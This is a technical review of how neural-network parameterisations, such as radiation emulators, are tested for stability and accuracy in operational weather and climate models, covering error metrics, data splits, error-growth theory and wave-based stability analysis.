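# The reliability of learned parameterisations in operational weather prediction: stability testing and accuracy testing

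## Parameterisations, neural emulators and the forecast models that host them

A numerical weather prediction program starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state and computes, in short steps, how that state will change over the coming days. Some of the most important processes, such as the absorption of sunlight by gases or the growth of cloud droplets, happen on scales far smaller than the program can resolve, so it estimates their combined effect with routines called parameterisations. Since the 1990s researchers have trained neural networks to do the same job, usually because a network runs faster. Many of these networks closely reproduce the original routine on stored data, but some of them crash the forecast model when built into it, and others let it run but make its forecasts worse. A forecasting centre that wants the speed therefore has to know what stability tests and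 accuracy tests can each establish.

### One step of a forecast model

A global model divides the atmosphere into columns of air and each column into layers. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), for example, runs a global model called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Its columns are about 9 km apart in the high-resolution configuration that Hogan and Bozzo (2018) described in *A new radiation scheme for the IFS*. According to ECMWF's 2025 review, *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*, the model has 137 levels and a nine-minute time step. A ten-day forecast therefore takes 1,600 steps, which ECMWF runs in about half an hour on some 50 supercomputer nodes.

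Two kinds of code run in every step. The dynamical core solves the equations of fluid motion on the grid: winds carry heat and moisture from one box to the next, and pressure differences accelerate the air. The physics schemes, which are the parameterisations, deal with radiation, clouds, convection, turbulence near the ground and so on. They typically work on one column at a time and use nothing from the neighbouring columns. Each scheme returns tendencies, meaning rates of change, for example a cooling of 2 kelvin per day in a certain layer. The model multiplies each tendency by the length of the step and adds the result to the state. Leaving out a good deal of numerical detail, one step is

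$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \Delta t\,\big[D(x_n) + P_1(x_n) + P_2(x_n) + \dots\big],$$

where $x_n$ is the state of the whole grid, $D$ the dynamical core, and each $P$ a physics scheme. (Real models call the parts in sequence. As Rasp (2019) notes in *Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases*, the physics typically comes before the dynamics, though it is arbitrary where one step ends and the next begins.) The new state is the input to the next step, so whatever one scheme gets wrong now becomes part of the input to every scheme nine minutes later.

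The need for the $P$ terms comes from averaging. Bracco, Brajart and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate*, start from a system whose true evolution is $\partial x/\partial t = F(x)$ and average it over a grid box, which an overbar denotes:

$$\frac{\partial \bar{x}}{\partial t} = F(\bar{x}) + \Pi, \qquad \Pi = \overline{F(x)} - F(\bar{x}).$$

The model stores only the averages, so it can compute $F(\bar{x})$ but not the leftover term $\Pi$, which would vanish if $F$ were linear. But $F$ is nonlinear. For example, a box that is half thick cloud and half clear sky lets through much more sunlight than a box under a uniform cloud of half the thickness, although the average cloud water is the same in both. A parameterisation estimates $\Pi$ from $\bar{x}$. It can never be exact, because many different arrangements inside the box share the same average.

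### Radiation: what it computes and what it costs

Radiation has attracted more neural networks than most other parts of the physics, and for longer. A radiation scheme takes the temperature, humidity, clouds and trace gases of a column, together with the angle of the sun and the properties of the surface. From these it computes fluxes, the energy streaming up and down through each boundary between layers, in watts per square metre. It treats sunlight (shortwave) and the thermal infrared emitted by the Earth and the air (longwave) separately. The heating rate of a layer then follows from the energy that stays in it:

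$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{g}{c_p}\,\frac{F_{\text{top}} - F_{\text{bottom}}}{p_{\text{bottom}} - p_{\text{top}}},$$

with $F$ the net downward flux at the top and bottom of the layer, $p$ the pressure there, $g$ gravity and $c_p$ the specific heat of air.

A layer's heating rate is inversely proportional to the pressure difference across it, so a network that replaces the scheme can produce large heating errors in thin layers from small errors in absorbed energy. If the network misjudges the energy absorbed by a layer by 1 watt per square metre, the heating rate is off by less than 0.1 kelvin per day when the layer spans 100 hectopascals (surface pressure is about 1,000). The error is more than 8 kelvin per day when the layer spans 1 hectopascal, as layers high in the atmosphere may. Meyer, Hogan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Emulation of 3D Cloud Radiative Effects*, corrected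 fluxes only in the lower atmosphere, partly for this reason.

Radiation calculations take a lot of computing time because gases absorb strongly at some wavelengths and hardly at all at neighbouring ones. A calculation that follows every absorption line needs between one and ten million single-wavelength calculations, as Hill, Fielding and Hogan (2025) explain in their course slides, *The ECMWF radiation scheme*. Forecast models group wavelengths with similar absorption, which reduces the number to a few hundred at most. RRTMG, a scheme that several centres share, uses 140 for the longwave and 112 for the shortwave. Jing, Xiao and colleagues (2026), who built a neural replacement for RRTMG at the China Meteorological Administration (CMA), estimate in *Machine learning based radiative parameterization scheme and its performance in operational reforecast* that running RRTMG at every grid point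 in every step would still take about as much computing time as the rest of the model combined.

Weather centres save computing time by calling the radiation scheme less often than every time step, and some also run it on a coarser grid. Hogan, Ahlgrimm and colleagues (2017), in *Radiation in numerical weather prediction*, compared the global models of seven centres. Six called radiation once an hour in their main high-resolution forecast, and the German weather service called it every 24 minutes. ECMWF computed radiation on a grid with about a tenth as many points as the rest of the model, and the German and Japanese services used a quarter as many. The American, British, French and Canadian centres kept the full grid.

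In ECMWF's experiments, calling the radiation scheme at every step was only marginally better than calling it hourly. Calling it every three hours was clearly worse, as expected, because it samples the sun's path across the sky at only about four angles. In daily forecasts for the summer of 2016, going from three-hourly to hourly calls cut temperature errors by up to 3%, and the gain persisted well into the forecast. Hourly calls triple the computation needed for radiation. Restoring the full radiation grid multiplies it by 6.25, but reduced errors by at most 1%, for a day or two. ECMWF has since moved most of its forecasts to hourly radiation.

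The benefit of a faster scheme therefore depends on the host model, the physics-based forecast model that contains the network. At ECMWF, radiation fell from 19% of the forecast model's computation in 2007 to about 5% in 2017, so even an instantaneous network could save only about 5%. By contrast, Song and Roh of the Korea Meteorological Administration report that making radiation 60 times faster cut their forecast model's total computing time by 87%, which implies that radiation had taken almost nine-tenths of it. CMA's model falls somewhere between the two. It already calls RRTMG hourly on a reduced grid, but the scheme still takes more time than any other part of the physics.

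Conventional methods without neural networks can also speed up radiation calculations. Hill and colleagues describe a new way of grouping wavelengths that needs 27 longwave terms instead of 140. It is slightly more accurate than RRTMG and makes the whole longwave calculation about five times faster.

### Two reasons to learn a parameterisation

In a learned parameterisation, the relation between input and output is fitted to data. Jing and colleagues sort the work into two categories, and the category affects how the result can be judged.

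An emulator is a neural network trained to reproduce an existing scheme in less computing time. Training data are easy to produce, because the developer can run the original scheme on as many columns as storage allows, and its output is the right answer for every input. According to ECMWF's newsletter, emulators also move more easily to new kinds of hardware and can make it practical to use a scheme that is too computationally demanding to run directly. Meyer and colleagues did this for ECMWF's SPARTACUS scheme, which accounts for light that enters and leaves clouds through their sides. The schemes in routine use ignore this effect, but SPARTACUS is about five times slower than the operational scheme. Meyer and colleagues kept a conventional scheme (Tripleclouds) and trained a network on the difference between the two. With about 1% more running time, they recovered the sideways effect with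 a typical error of 20 to 30%. Because the effect is a modest correction, an error of that size has little influence on the total.

An emulator, though, can at best reproduce the scheme it copies with less computation. A perfect copy of RRTMG would give exactly the same forecast as RRTMG.

Other developers want better physics than any existing scheme offers, so they train on simulations fine enough to resolve the process itself. Rasp reviews two ways of doing this for clouds. One embeds a small cloud model with 4 km spacing inside each 200 km column of a climate model and trains the network on the tendencies that the small model produces. Brenowitz and Bretherton instead ran a 4 km simulation over a larger area and averaged it to 160 km. They subtracted the change that the averaged winds would cause and trained on the remainder. This method assumes that the coarse model's winds behave like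 the averaged ones, and nothing forces the remainder to conserve energy or water. Such a network might outperform the scheme it replaces, but checking its output for a new atmospheric state requires running the computationally demanding simulation again.

Both kinds differ from weather models that replace the physics entirely with a network trained on past weather. These models typically step forward six hours at a time, and ECMWF has run one daily since February 2025, with better scores than the IFS on most measures. Learned parameterisations will still have a use, because ECMWF expects to keep physics-based models for the foreseeable future. Physics-based models supply a much wider range of products, can act as a backup in unprecedented conditions, and generate training data where observations are sparse.

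### Offline and online

Rasp describes the usual workflow in three steps: build a training set from a reference simulation, fit the network and check its predictions against held-back data, then put it into the model in place of the old scheme. The check against held-back data is an offline test, in which the network receives stored inputs and its outputs are scored but do not affect any simulation. In an online, or coupled, run, the network sits inside the host model, and its tendencies change the state it receives at later steps. A host model that contains a learned parameterisation is called a hybrid model. At ECMWF, a radiation network would replace only the call to the radiation scheme. The model would still interpolate its fields to the coarse radiation grid before the call and interpolate the fluxes back afterwards.

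(Bracco and colleagues also use "online" for training a network while it is coupled to the model. That is a way of making a network. An online run is a way of using one, and any network can go through it however its developers trained it.)

Online runs are almost as old as the idea. According to Meyer and colleagues, one of the first neural emulators of longwave radiation dates from 1996. At ECMWF, Chevallier, Morcrette and colleagues (2000), in *Use of a neural-network-based long-wave radiative-transfer scheme*, tested a successor called NeuroFlux in direct comparisons with other radiation codes, in climate simulations and in ten-day forecasts. They found it about as accurate as the operational scheme and seven times faster, with a negligible effect on the simulations. Rasp counts this as the first learned parameterisation to run online. It did not age well. When ECMWF added levels beyond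 the original 50, the emulator lost both accuracy and speed, as Morcrette and colleagues reported in 2008. (The CMA network has the same weakness: any change to the model's levels means training it again.)

In the United States, researchers emulated parts of the climate model of the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and Chalikov, in *Using Neural Networks for Fast and Accurate Approximation of Long Wave Radiation*, estimated that the physics took up about 80% of the model's computing and longwave radiation about 70% of the physics, which is more than half of the total. Their 2005 emulator ran 35 to 80 times faster than the original longwave scheme, with typical heating-rate errors of about 0.3 kelvin per day. Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and Belochitski (2008) then replaced the shortwave scheme as well and ran decadal climate simulations with both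 networks.

### What operational use adds

A research group chooses the dates it simulates, and if a run crashes it can change the network and try again. Rasp acknowledges that in the 2018 work with the embedded cloud model, the team "managed to engineer a stable model", but that small changes to the training data or inputs then made the simulation blow up.

A forecasting centre has much less room for a failed run. Its forecasts start at fixed hours, each from a new estimate of the atmosphere that combines the latest observations with an earlier short forecast, so each start gives the network a state on which nobody has tested it. Users are also waiting, so the centre has few minutes to spare for rerunning a forecast that stops halfway. When ECMWF's radiation code became about a third faster in 2017, the centre could have used the saved time to call radiation every two hours instead of three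 in the ensemble, the set of parallel forecasts that expresses uncertainty. This would have measurably improved the forecasts. Hogan and colleagues record that the centre instead used the time to lengthen the buffer between the usual end of the run and the delivery deadline.

Reliability is harder to achieve because the scheme is called so many times. A global grid with 9 km spacing has about six million columns. Radiation is calculated for a tenth of them at each hourly call, and a ten-day forecast makes 240 calls. A network that replaced the radiation scheme would therefore have to produce roughly 150 million column profiles per forecast, and a bad enough result in a single column can stop the run. At a failure rate of one in a hundred, which may look small in a research paper, a centre that runs two forecasts a day would lose about seven a year.

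Testing a learned parameterisation involves three separate questions. The first is whether the network is accurate on stored data. The second is whether the hybrid model is stable, meaning that it finishes its runs. The third is whether the finished forecast is good compared with the host model's own forecast and with the weather that followed. An offline test directly addresses only the first question, because its inputs come from a model that the network has never disturbed. A hybrid model can finish its runs and still produce poor forecasts, for example by reaching day ten with the stratosphere several degrees too warm. Good average scores over the forecasts that finished can also hide the ones that did not.

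## Tests on held-out data

A network's score in an offline test depends heavily on which error measure its developers report and which stored columns they hold back from training.

### Error measures

Let $y_i$ be the reference value for case $i$, for example the heating rate that RRTMG computes in one layer of one column, and let $\hat{y}_i$ be the network's value. Over $N$ cases, the mean squared error (MSE), the mean absolute error (MAE) and the coefficient of determination ($R^2$) are

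$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\hat{y}_i - y_i|, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the reference values. Networks usually train on the MSE. Its square root, the RMSE, has the same units as the quantity itself.

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives more weight to rare large errors than mean absolute error (MAE) does. If a network is perfect in 999 layers out of 1,000 and wrong by 10 kelvin per day in the other, its MAE is 0.01 kelvin per day, which looks harmless, but its RMSE is 0.32 kelvin per day.

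$R^2$ is 1 for a perfect network and 0 for one that always predicts the mean. It has no units, so it can be compared between quantities, but it depends on how much the reference varies. An $R^2$ of 0.99 means that the RMSE is a tenth of the quantity's standard deviation, which may or may not be small enough. Shortwave heating ranges from zero at night to several kelvin per day in sunlight, so part of a network's $R^2$ comes simply from distinguishing day from night.

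A single score for the whole column combines thick layers with thin ones, where heating errors can be much larger. Developers therefore often plot the error at each level, sometimes with percentiles. The band between the 5th and 95th percentiles contains the middle 90% of the errors but does not show how large the other 10% are. An ECMWF forecast would need 150 million column profiles, so that 10% would be 15 million profiles.

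### The CMA radiation emulator

The China Meteorological Administration (CMA) has a replacement for RRTMG that has undergone a thorough offline test of this kind. In the version of *Machine learning based radiation emulation* that went to public review in August 2026, Jing, Xiao and colleagues describe it as a residual convolutional network that handles one column at a time, as RRTMG does. A convolutional network slides small filters along the column, so the result for each atmospheric layer depends first on the layers next to it. "Residual" means that each block of the network computes a correction to its input and adds it on, which makes deep networks easier to train. The CMA network has three such blocks, plus fully connected layers that combine information from the whole column, which is necessary because a high cloud shades everything below it.

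The inputs are profiles of pressure, temperature, trace gases, aerosols and clouds, together with surface properties and, for sunlight, the angle of the sun. RRTMG takes some cloud properties separately for each group of wavelengths, and the developers merged these. Jing and colleagues report 22 input channels for the shortwave network and 20 for the longwave one, each padded to 89 levels. Both networks return six profiles: upward flux, downward flux and heating rate, each with and without clouds. The heating rate follows from the fluxes, but nothing in the networks' design forces the predicted heating rates to agree with the predicted fluxes. The team also tried a fully connected network of similar size, which was less accurate, and a larger one with attention modules, which gave no noticeable improvement.

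To generate training data, the team ran the forecast model with RRTMG on a 25 km grid, in consecutive five-day forecasts covering 2022, and saved columns every 25 hours. This produced about 60 terabytes of shortwave data and 76 of longwave data. They randomly sampled 4.9 terabytes to train the shortwave network and about 0.5 to validate it, and used slightly smaller samples for the longwave network. Training the shortwave network took 68 hours on eight graphics processors.

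The reported errors are very small. The MAE is below 0.005 kelvin per day for longwave heating and below 0.015 for shortwave heating at every level. For shortwave fluxes, it is below 0.01 watts per square metre at most levels. The longwave heating error is less than a sixtieth of the typical error of NCAR's 2005 emulator, although the two teams measured error differently. The remaining errors are mostly near the top of the model and, for longwave heating, also in the lower atmosphere.

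However, when Jing and colleagues discuss making the coupled model stable, they describe the network's own heating rates as having a relatively large error, and they recompute the heating from the predicted fluxes. This description is hard to reconcile with an error of 0.005 kelvin per day, unless the large errors occur in too few cases to affect the average much.

### What a global average can hide

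In the public review of *Machine learning based radiation emulation* (2026), the second referee raised the concern on 30 October 2026 that the reported errors are averages over the globe and long periods. Such averages can reveal broad biases, but a weather forecast depends on what happens in particular regions over hours and days.

An MAE of 0.005 kelvin per day could mean that every column is off by 0.005, or that one column in 200 is off by a full kelvin per day and the rest are perfect. If those bad columns all lie in the same typhoon, the typhoon forecast suffers. The MAE also discards the sign of the error. A region where the network always heats slightly too much can have the same MAE as one where its errors alternate in sign, but only the first region will warm steadily.

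The referee asked for the largest errors at the scales that matter for weather, and for the period and area that the validation columns cover. The referee also asked whether the sample adequately represents high and low terrain, clouds and aerosols, and recommended reconsidering the paper after major revisions. By 3 November, Jing had posted a reply to the first referee but not to the second. These comments do not prove that the CMA errors are concentrated in a few places. The developers already have the data to produce a map of the errors and a list of the worst cases, which would show whether they are.

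Such a list can be useful even for a very accurate network. The emulators in *A Deep-Learning Framework for the Generalized Emulation of Atmospheric Radiative Transfer* (2026) compute the microwave radiation that a satellite would measure, expressed as brightness temperature. Their errors are typically 0.05 kelvin or less, but two of the emulators are off by more than 1 kelvin in 0.006% and 0.013% of test cases. The developers trace such large errors to inputs outside the range of the training data. A radiation scheme that failed at the lower of those rates would return about 9,000 bad profiles in a forecast that requires 150 million.

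### Which columns to hold out

Good practice is to divide the data into three sets. The network learns from the training set, and the developers use the validation set to choose between versions of it. These repeated choices gradually tune the network to the validation set too, so the developers use the test set only at the end. Outside meteorology, people usually divide the data at random. This causes trouble with atmospheric data because the air at one place and time closely resembles the air nearby and an hour later, so a randomly chosen test case is likely to have a near-copy in the training set.

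Yaradoddi, Wang and Serghine (2026), in *From Sea Surface Height to Velocity*, measured how much the choice of held-out data can affect a network's test error. Their network estimates ocean currents from the height of the sea surface, using hourly maps from an ocean simulation, cut into patches. When they divided the patches at random, 96% of the held-out patches had a training patch from the same place one hour earlier or later. The network's error was 0.0138 metres per second, slightly worse than the 0.0132 from plain interpolation between the neighbouring training patches. When they trained the same design on one period and tested it on a later one, the error was 0.0646 metres per second, 4.7 times as large and hardly better than that of the standard textbook formula (0.0687). Changes to the training then reduced the error to 0.0486, but the random split would have given little sign that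 they were needed.

The CMA team also drew its training and validation data at random from the same runs. Their case is less extreme because successive outputs are 25 hours apart, but columns 25 km apart at the same moment can be very similar, and the sample is dense. Judging from the file sizes, about 8% of the shortwave data went into training. If the team picked columns one by one at that rate, about half of the validation columns have at least one of their eight immediate neighbours in the training set. The published errors therefore probably measure how well the network fills gaps within the weather of 2022. How much worse it would do on another year is unknown, and the figure from the ocean study can't be applied here.

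One way to make the test set more independent is to split the data into blocks of time. The worked example in *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part I* (2022) uses storm images taken five minutes apart. It trains on data up to June 2019 and assigns alternate weeks of the rest of that year to validation and testing. In *Deep Learning Based Cloud Cover Parameterization for ICON* (2021), Grundner, Beucler and colleagues train neural networks to estimate how much of a grid box is cloudy in ICON, a German weather and climate model. They also split their data into blocks of time, because a random split would have spread strongly correlated samples across the subsets.

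They then tested networks trained on a global simulation against a regional one that used different physics schemes. The networks reproduced its cloud cover, though the version that uses the whole column as input did not transfer perfectly. The team found that it relied too much on humidity and cloud ice. In their stored data, about 7% of the cloudy boxes contain no cloud water, because the model computes cloud cover before another scheme changes the cloud water in the same step. A network trained and scored on such data learns this mismatch, and its offline score cannot show the error.

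Climate researchers test on climates that are absent from the training data. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021), Beucler, Gentine and colleagues trained models on simulations whose surface was 4 kelvin colder than today's and tested them on simulations up to 4 kelvin warmer than today. They also took the training, validation and test data from different three-month periods of each simulation.

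Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, got a similar test out of existing data by holding out seasons. They trained 336 networks, each on one season in one region, and tested each on the other three seasons. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they did not compare raw errors. They divided the error on season $j$ of a network trained on season $i$ by the error on season $j$ of a network trained on that same season:

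$$e_r(i,j) = \frac{L(f_i(X_j))}{L(f_j(X_j))},$$

where $L$ is the MAE, $f_i$ the network trained on season $i$, and $X_j$ the test data from season $j$. A ratio of 2 means that unfamiliar data doubled the error. The ratio generally rose as the test season became statistically less like the training season, across regions, output variables and seven network designs. In a further test on radiation at the surface, a simple physical formula with 38 adjustable parameters lost the least accuracy on unfamiliar seasons, although on familiar ones it was much less accurate than the networks.

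These tests are harsher than operational forecasting requires, because a weather centre can train on every season. Testing on a later year is more natural for a centre, ideally with the extremes scored separately. The seasonal results still matter because they show that a network's error on data like its training data is a poor predictor of its error on unfamiliar data.

### An aerosol emulator tested only offline

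Some developers test their emulators only offline, and say so. *Assessing Emulator Design and Training for Modal Aerosol Microphysics Parameterizations in E3SMv2* (Ahmed, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) describes an emulator for E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model. The emulator predicts how 20 concentrations of aerosol particles and related gases change over 30 minutes in cloud-free air. These changes span many orders of magnitude, and a network trained on the raw values fits the largest ones well and the small ones badly, so the team trained on their cube roots. They compared 25 network sizes on a validation set and evaluated the chosen one on a separate test set, where its $R^2$ was around 0.99 for all 20 quantities. Earlier aerosol emulators had $R^2$ values from about 0.48 to 0.99.

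The data come from ten snapshots of a simulation, taken at midnight Universal Time on 1 to 10 January, and the team split the 6.6 million samples at random into training and test sets. Every place on Earth therefore appears at only one local time of day and in one season, and test cells are next to training cells from the same snapshot. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately used one season to compare network designs under controlled conditions, and the scores are suitable for that comparison. The team warns against judging an emulator by a single aggregate score. They still need to test full seasonal cycles and run emulators inside E3SM to check numerical stability and the effect on multi-year statistics.

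### States that no archive contains

Better splits and fuller error statistics would make an offline test more informative, but its inputs would still be states from the host model running with the original scheme $P$. The test estimates the average size of $f(x) - P(x)$ over these states $x$, where $f$ is the network. A forecast with the network depends on the same difference over the states that the hybrid model produces, which $f$ partly determines.

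If a network cools a thin layer near the model top slightly too little, the layer is warmer an hour later than it would have been, and the network receives the higher temperature as input. RRTMG would cool the warmer layer more strongly, because warmer air emits more infrared radiation, and this would tend to bring the temperature back down. We cannot tell from the archive whether the network does the same at a temperature that never occurred in its training data. If it does not, the error can grow from one call to the next.

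The CMA network was trained on five-day forecasts on a 25 km grid and then run in ten-day forecasts on a 12.5 km grid, which can represent sharper extremes. Of the first 50 of these ten-day forecasts, 18% stopped early. Jing and colleagues traced most of the failures to inputs more extreme than anything in the training set, for example in typhoons and in the cold of high latitudes. Developers can add more typhoons and polar winters to a test set in advance, but they can only obtain the states that a network's own errors produce by running the hybrid model.

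## Theory: how small errors grow when the network feeds back into the forecast

A hybrid model can introduce an error at each of the 1,600 steps of a ten-day forecast, and later steps may enlarge or shrink it. A short derivation shows how much of this process an offline score measures.

### The error recursion

Let $x_n$ be the state of the host model after $n$ steps with its original scheme $P$, and $\tilde{x}_n$ the state of the hybrid model, which uses the network $f$ instead. Both start from the same analysis of the weather. Let $M$ stand for the rest of the model, including the old state to which each step adds its changes, and let $P$ and $f$ stand for the change that the scheme or network makes over one step. Then

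$$x_{n+1} = M(x_n) + P(x_n), \qquad \tilde{x}_{n+1} = M(\tilde{x}_n) + f(\tilde{x}_n).$$

The error is $e_n = \tilde{x}_n - x_n$. Subtracting the two equations, and then adding and subtracting $f(x_n)$, gives

$$e_{n+1} = \big[M(\tilde{x}_n) - M(x_n)\big] + \big[f(\tilde{x}_n) - f(x_n)\big] + \big[f(x_n) - P(x_n)\big].$$

The brackets with $M$ and with $f(\tilde{x}_n)$ contain the model's response to the error it already has. While that error is small, the response is nearly proportional to it, and a Jacobian describes it: a matrix in which each entry is the change in one output per unit change in one input. The remaining bracket is the fresh error $\varepsilon(x_n)$, the mistake that the network makes on an undisturbed state. So

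$$e_{n+1} \approx (J_M + J_f)\,e_n + \varepsilon(x_n).$$

*Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) derives the same recursion for networks that replace an entire simulation. It points out that training and validation control only $\varepsilon$, and that developers rarely examine the Jacobian.

To get a feel for the sizes, suppose that the Jacobian is a single number $\alpha$ and that the fresh error is the same at every step. The error after $n$ steps is then

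$$e_n = \varepsilon\,(1 + \alpha + \dots + \alpha^{n-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{\alpha^n - 1}{\alpha - 1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.99$, the error levels off at 100 times the fresh error. With $\alpha = 1$, it reaches 1,600 times the fresh error by day ten, and with $\alpha = 1.01$ about 800 million times, if nothing else intervenes. Better training might make $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller, but at $\alpha = 1.01$ error growth cancels that improvement in 232 steps, or about a day and a half.

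An offline score constrains $J_f$ a little. If $f$ and $P$ agreed exactly on every state in some region, their derivatives there would agree too, but stored columns vary a lot in some ways and hardly at all in others. For example, neighbouring layers usually warm and cool together, so few stored columns have every other layer slightly too warm. The network's response to such a pattern therefore has almost no effect on its score.

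### An accurate emulator that fails and a crude one that does not

Suppose a column has just two quantities, $a$ and $b$, both measured as departures from normal. In the archive, $a$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $b$ has a standard deviation of 0.01. The true scheme halves both at every step, so its tendencies are $-0.5a$ and $-0.5b$ per step, and the rest of the model does not change them.

Emulator A is exact for $a$ but has the wrong sign for $b$: it returns $+0.1b$, so $b$ grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step. Emulator B returns 80% of every tendency, so both quantities shrink to 0.6 of their value instead of 0.5. Scoring the two tendencies together gives

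$$R^2_A = 1 - \frac{(0.6 \times 0.01)^2}{0.5^2\,(1 + 0.01^2)} \approx 0.9999, \qquad R^2_B = 1 - \frac{0.1^2}{0.5^2} = 0.96.$$

In a coupled run with emulator A, a typical $b$ of 0.01 passes 1 after 49 steps and 100 after 97. This would take about two days and four days if the model called the emulator hourly, as most centres do with radiation. Emulator B damps every anomaly and never fails, although A looks far better before coupling.

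B is not a good emulator either. If another process adds a constant amount $F$ to $a$ at every step, $a$ settles at $2F$ with the true scheme and at $2.5F$ with emulator B, which is 25% too large. The hybrid model would finish every run with a biased atmosphere.

A developer who scored the two outputs separately would catch the problem with A, because its $R^2$ for $b$ alone is $-0.44$. This is harder in a real column, where the pattern that grows is usually a combination of many levels and several variables. The network can score well on each output and still respond wrongly to the combination.

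Whether A fails also depends on the host model. If another part of the model, such as numerical diffusion, removed a further 15% of $b$ per step, $b$ would shrink to 0.95 of its previous value and the same network would be stable. A network that runs well in one model may therefore crash another.

### Drift out of the training data

Emulator A makes the same relative mistake however large $b$ becomes. Real networks can get much worse once the state is unlike anything in their training data. The same algebra shows where this enters. Adding and subtracting $P(\tilde{x}_n)$ instead of $f(x_n)$ gives the version that Jing and colleagues derive for the CMA model:

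$$e_{n+1} \approx (J_M + J_P)\,e_n + \varepsilon(\tilde{x}_n).$$

This version uses the original model's Jacobian, so all of the network's inaccuracy is in the fresh error. That error now depends on $\tilde{x}_n$, the state that the hybrid model has reached. The two versions agree for small errors because $\varepsilon(\tilde{x}_n) \approx \varepsilon(x_n) + (J_f - J_P)\,e_n$.

Far from the training data, nothing keeps $\varepsilon$ small. The CMA network is built from rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its output can keep rising or falling without limit outside the range of its training data. Brenowitz, Henn and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics*, compared such a network with a random forest, a method that averages the training examples most similar to the input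 and so cannot return a value outside their range. Both learned the heating and moistening by clouds from the same simulation with a 3 km grid. The network had the higher $R^2$ at every level, but it crashed a model with a 200 km grid about seven days into a ten-day forecast. The forest finished the forecast but was still inaccurate, because its atmosphere started to dry out after a few days. Until the crash, the network forecast the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, better than the other schemes they compared.

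A hybrid model can reach unfamiliar states in several ways. The weather may be extreme, as in the typhoons that stopped CMA forecasts. An unstable pattern may grow, like $b$ in emulator A. A small error that always has the same sign may also slowly push the climate in one direction. In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026), an early network for cloud droplets, ice and rain in ICON let the tropics warm and the high latitudes cool for about 1.3 years before the model crashed.

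Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, describe how one such failure unfolded. They used a network to correct the temperature, humidity and winds of a climate model with a 200 km grid, and trained separate detectors to recognise columns unlike the network's training data. The model crashed on day 38, when temperatures in the upper tropical atmosphere shot up, but the tropics had been too warm well before then. Tropical columns were already among the hottest in the training data, so a little extra warmth took them beyond it. Parallel runs switched the correction off wherever a detector found an unfamiliar column. Two detectors flagged the equatorial columns before the time of the spike, and neither of their runs crashed.

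In the runs with wind corrections, the detectors soon flagged 40 to 70% of the globe. I doubt the network caused all of these flags.

 Where the correction is off, the coarse model returns to its own biased climate, which also differs from the training data.

An occasional correct step does not correct a state that has already drifted. In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026), a network replaces part of a coupled simulation outside meteorology. Runs with the best network crashed after about 557 steps, and they still crashed at about the same point when the true solver took over one step in every 50. This follows from the recursion, in which a correct call removes only that step's fresh error and leaves the accumulated error $e_n$ in place.

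### Coupling a network to gravity waves

If the Jacobian determines whether small errors grow, developers could in principle calculate it before any coupled run. In the simplest version, they raise the temperature or humidity at one level of a single column and check whether the network's response tends to undo the change. *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026) reports a check of this kind and describes it as a one-step heuristic that cannot replace coupled runs or an analysis of how perturbations grow.

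A single-column test leaves out the air's motion. When a network heats a column, the air there rises, cools and carries moisture upwards, which changes the network's input. The disturbance also spreads to neighbouring columns as a gravity wave, a wave in which buoyancy is the restoring force. Some networks that ran well in a single column crashed a three-dimensional model.

Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, therefore coupled the linearised network to a simplified set of wave equations in two dimensions, height and one horizontal direction:

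$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial t} = -\bar{q}_z\,w + Q_q, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial t} = -\bar{s}_z\,w + Q_s, \qquad \frac{\partial w}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial^2}{\partial x^2}\big(A^{-1}B\big) - d\,w.$$

Here $q$, $s$ and $w$ are small disturbances in humidity, heat content and vertical wind, and $\bar{q}_z$ and $\bar{s}_z$ are the normal changes of humidity and heat content with height. $Q_q$ and $Q_s$ are the moistening and heating that the network's Jacobian gives for the disturbance. $B$ is the buoyancy, which depends on $s$. The operator $A$ comes from the conservation of mass, and $d$ is a friction that acts over five days.

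For a wave with horizontal wavenumber $k$ ($2\pi$ divided by the wavelength), the three equations reduce to one matrix acting on the profiles of $q$, $s$ and $w$. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ corresponds to one wave pattern, or mode, which grows at the rate $\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)$ and travels at speed $-\mathrm{Im}(\lambda)/k$. Because the calculation treats each wavelength separately, it takes far less computation than a coupled simulation.

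They first applied it to a network trained on a simulation of an ocean-covered planet with a 4 km grid. This network took humidity and temperature from every level as inputs, and it crashed its host model after six days. In an earlier version of the work, leaving out the upper levels had given a stable scheme. The wave analysis results below count modes that grow by more than 0.05 per day.

| Upper-level inputs kept | Fastest growing mode | Coupled run |
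| --- | --- | --- |
| Humidity and temperature | 50 m/s | Crashed |
| Humidity only | 50 m/s | None reported |
| Temperature only | 100 m/s | None reported |
| Neither | 1 m/s | Stable |

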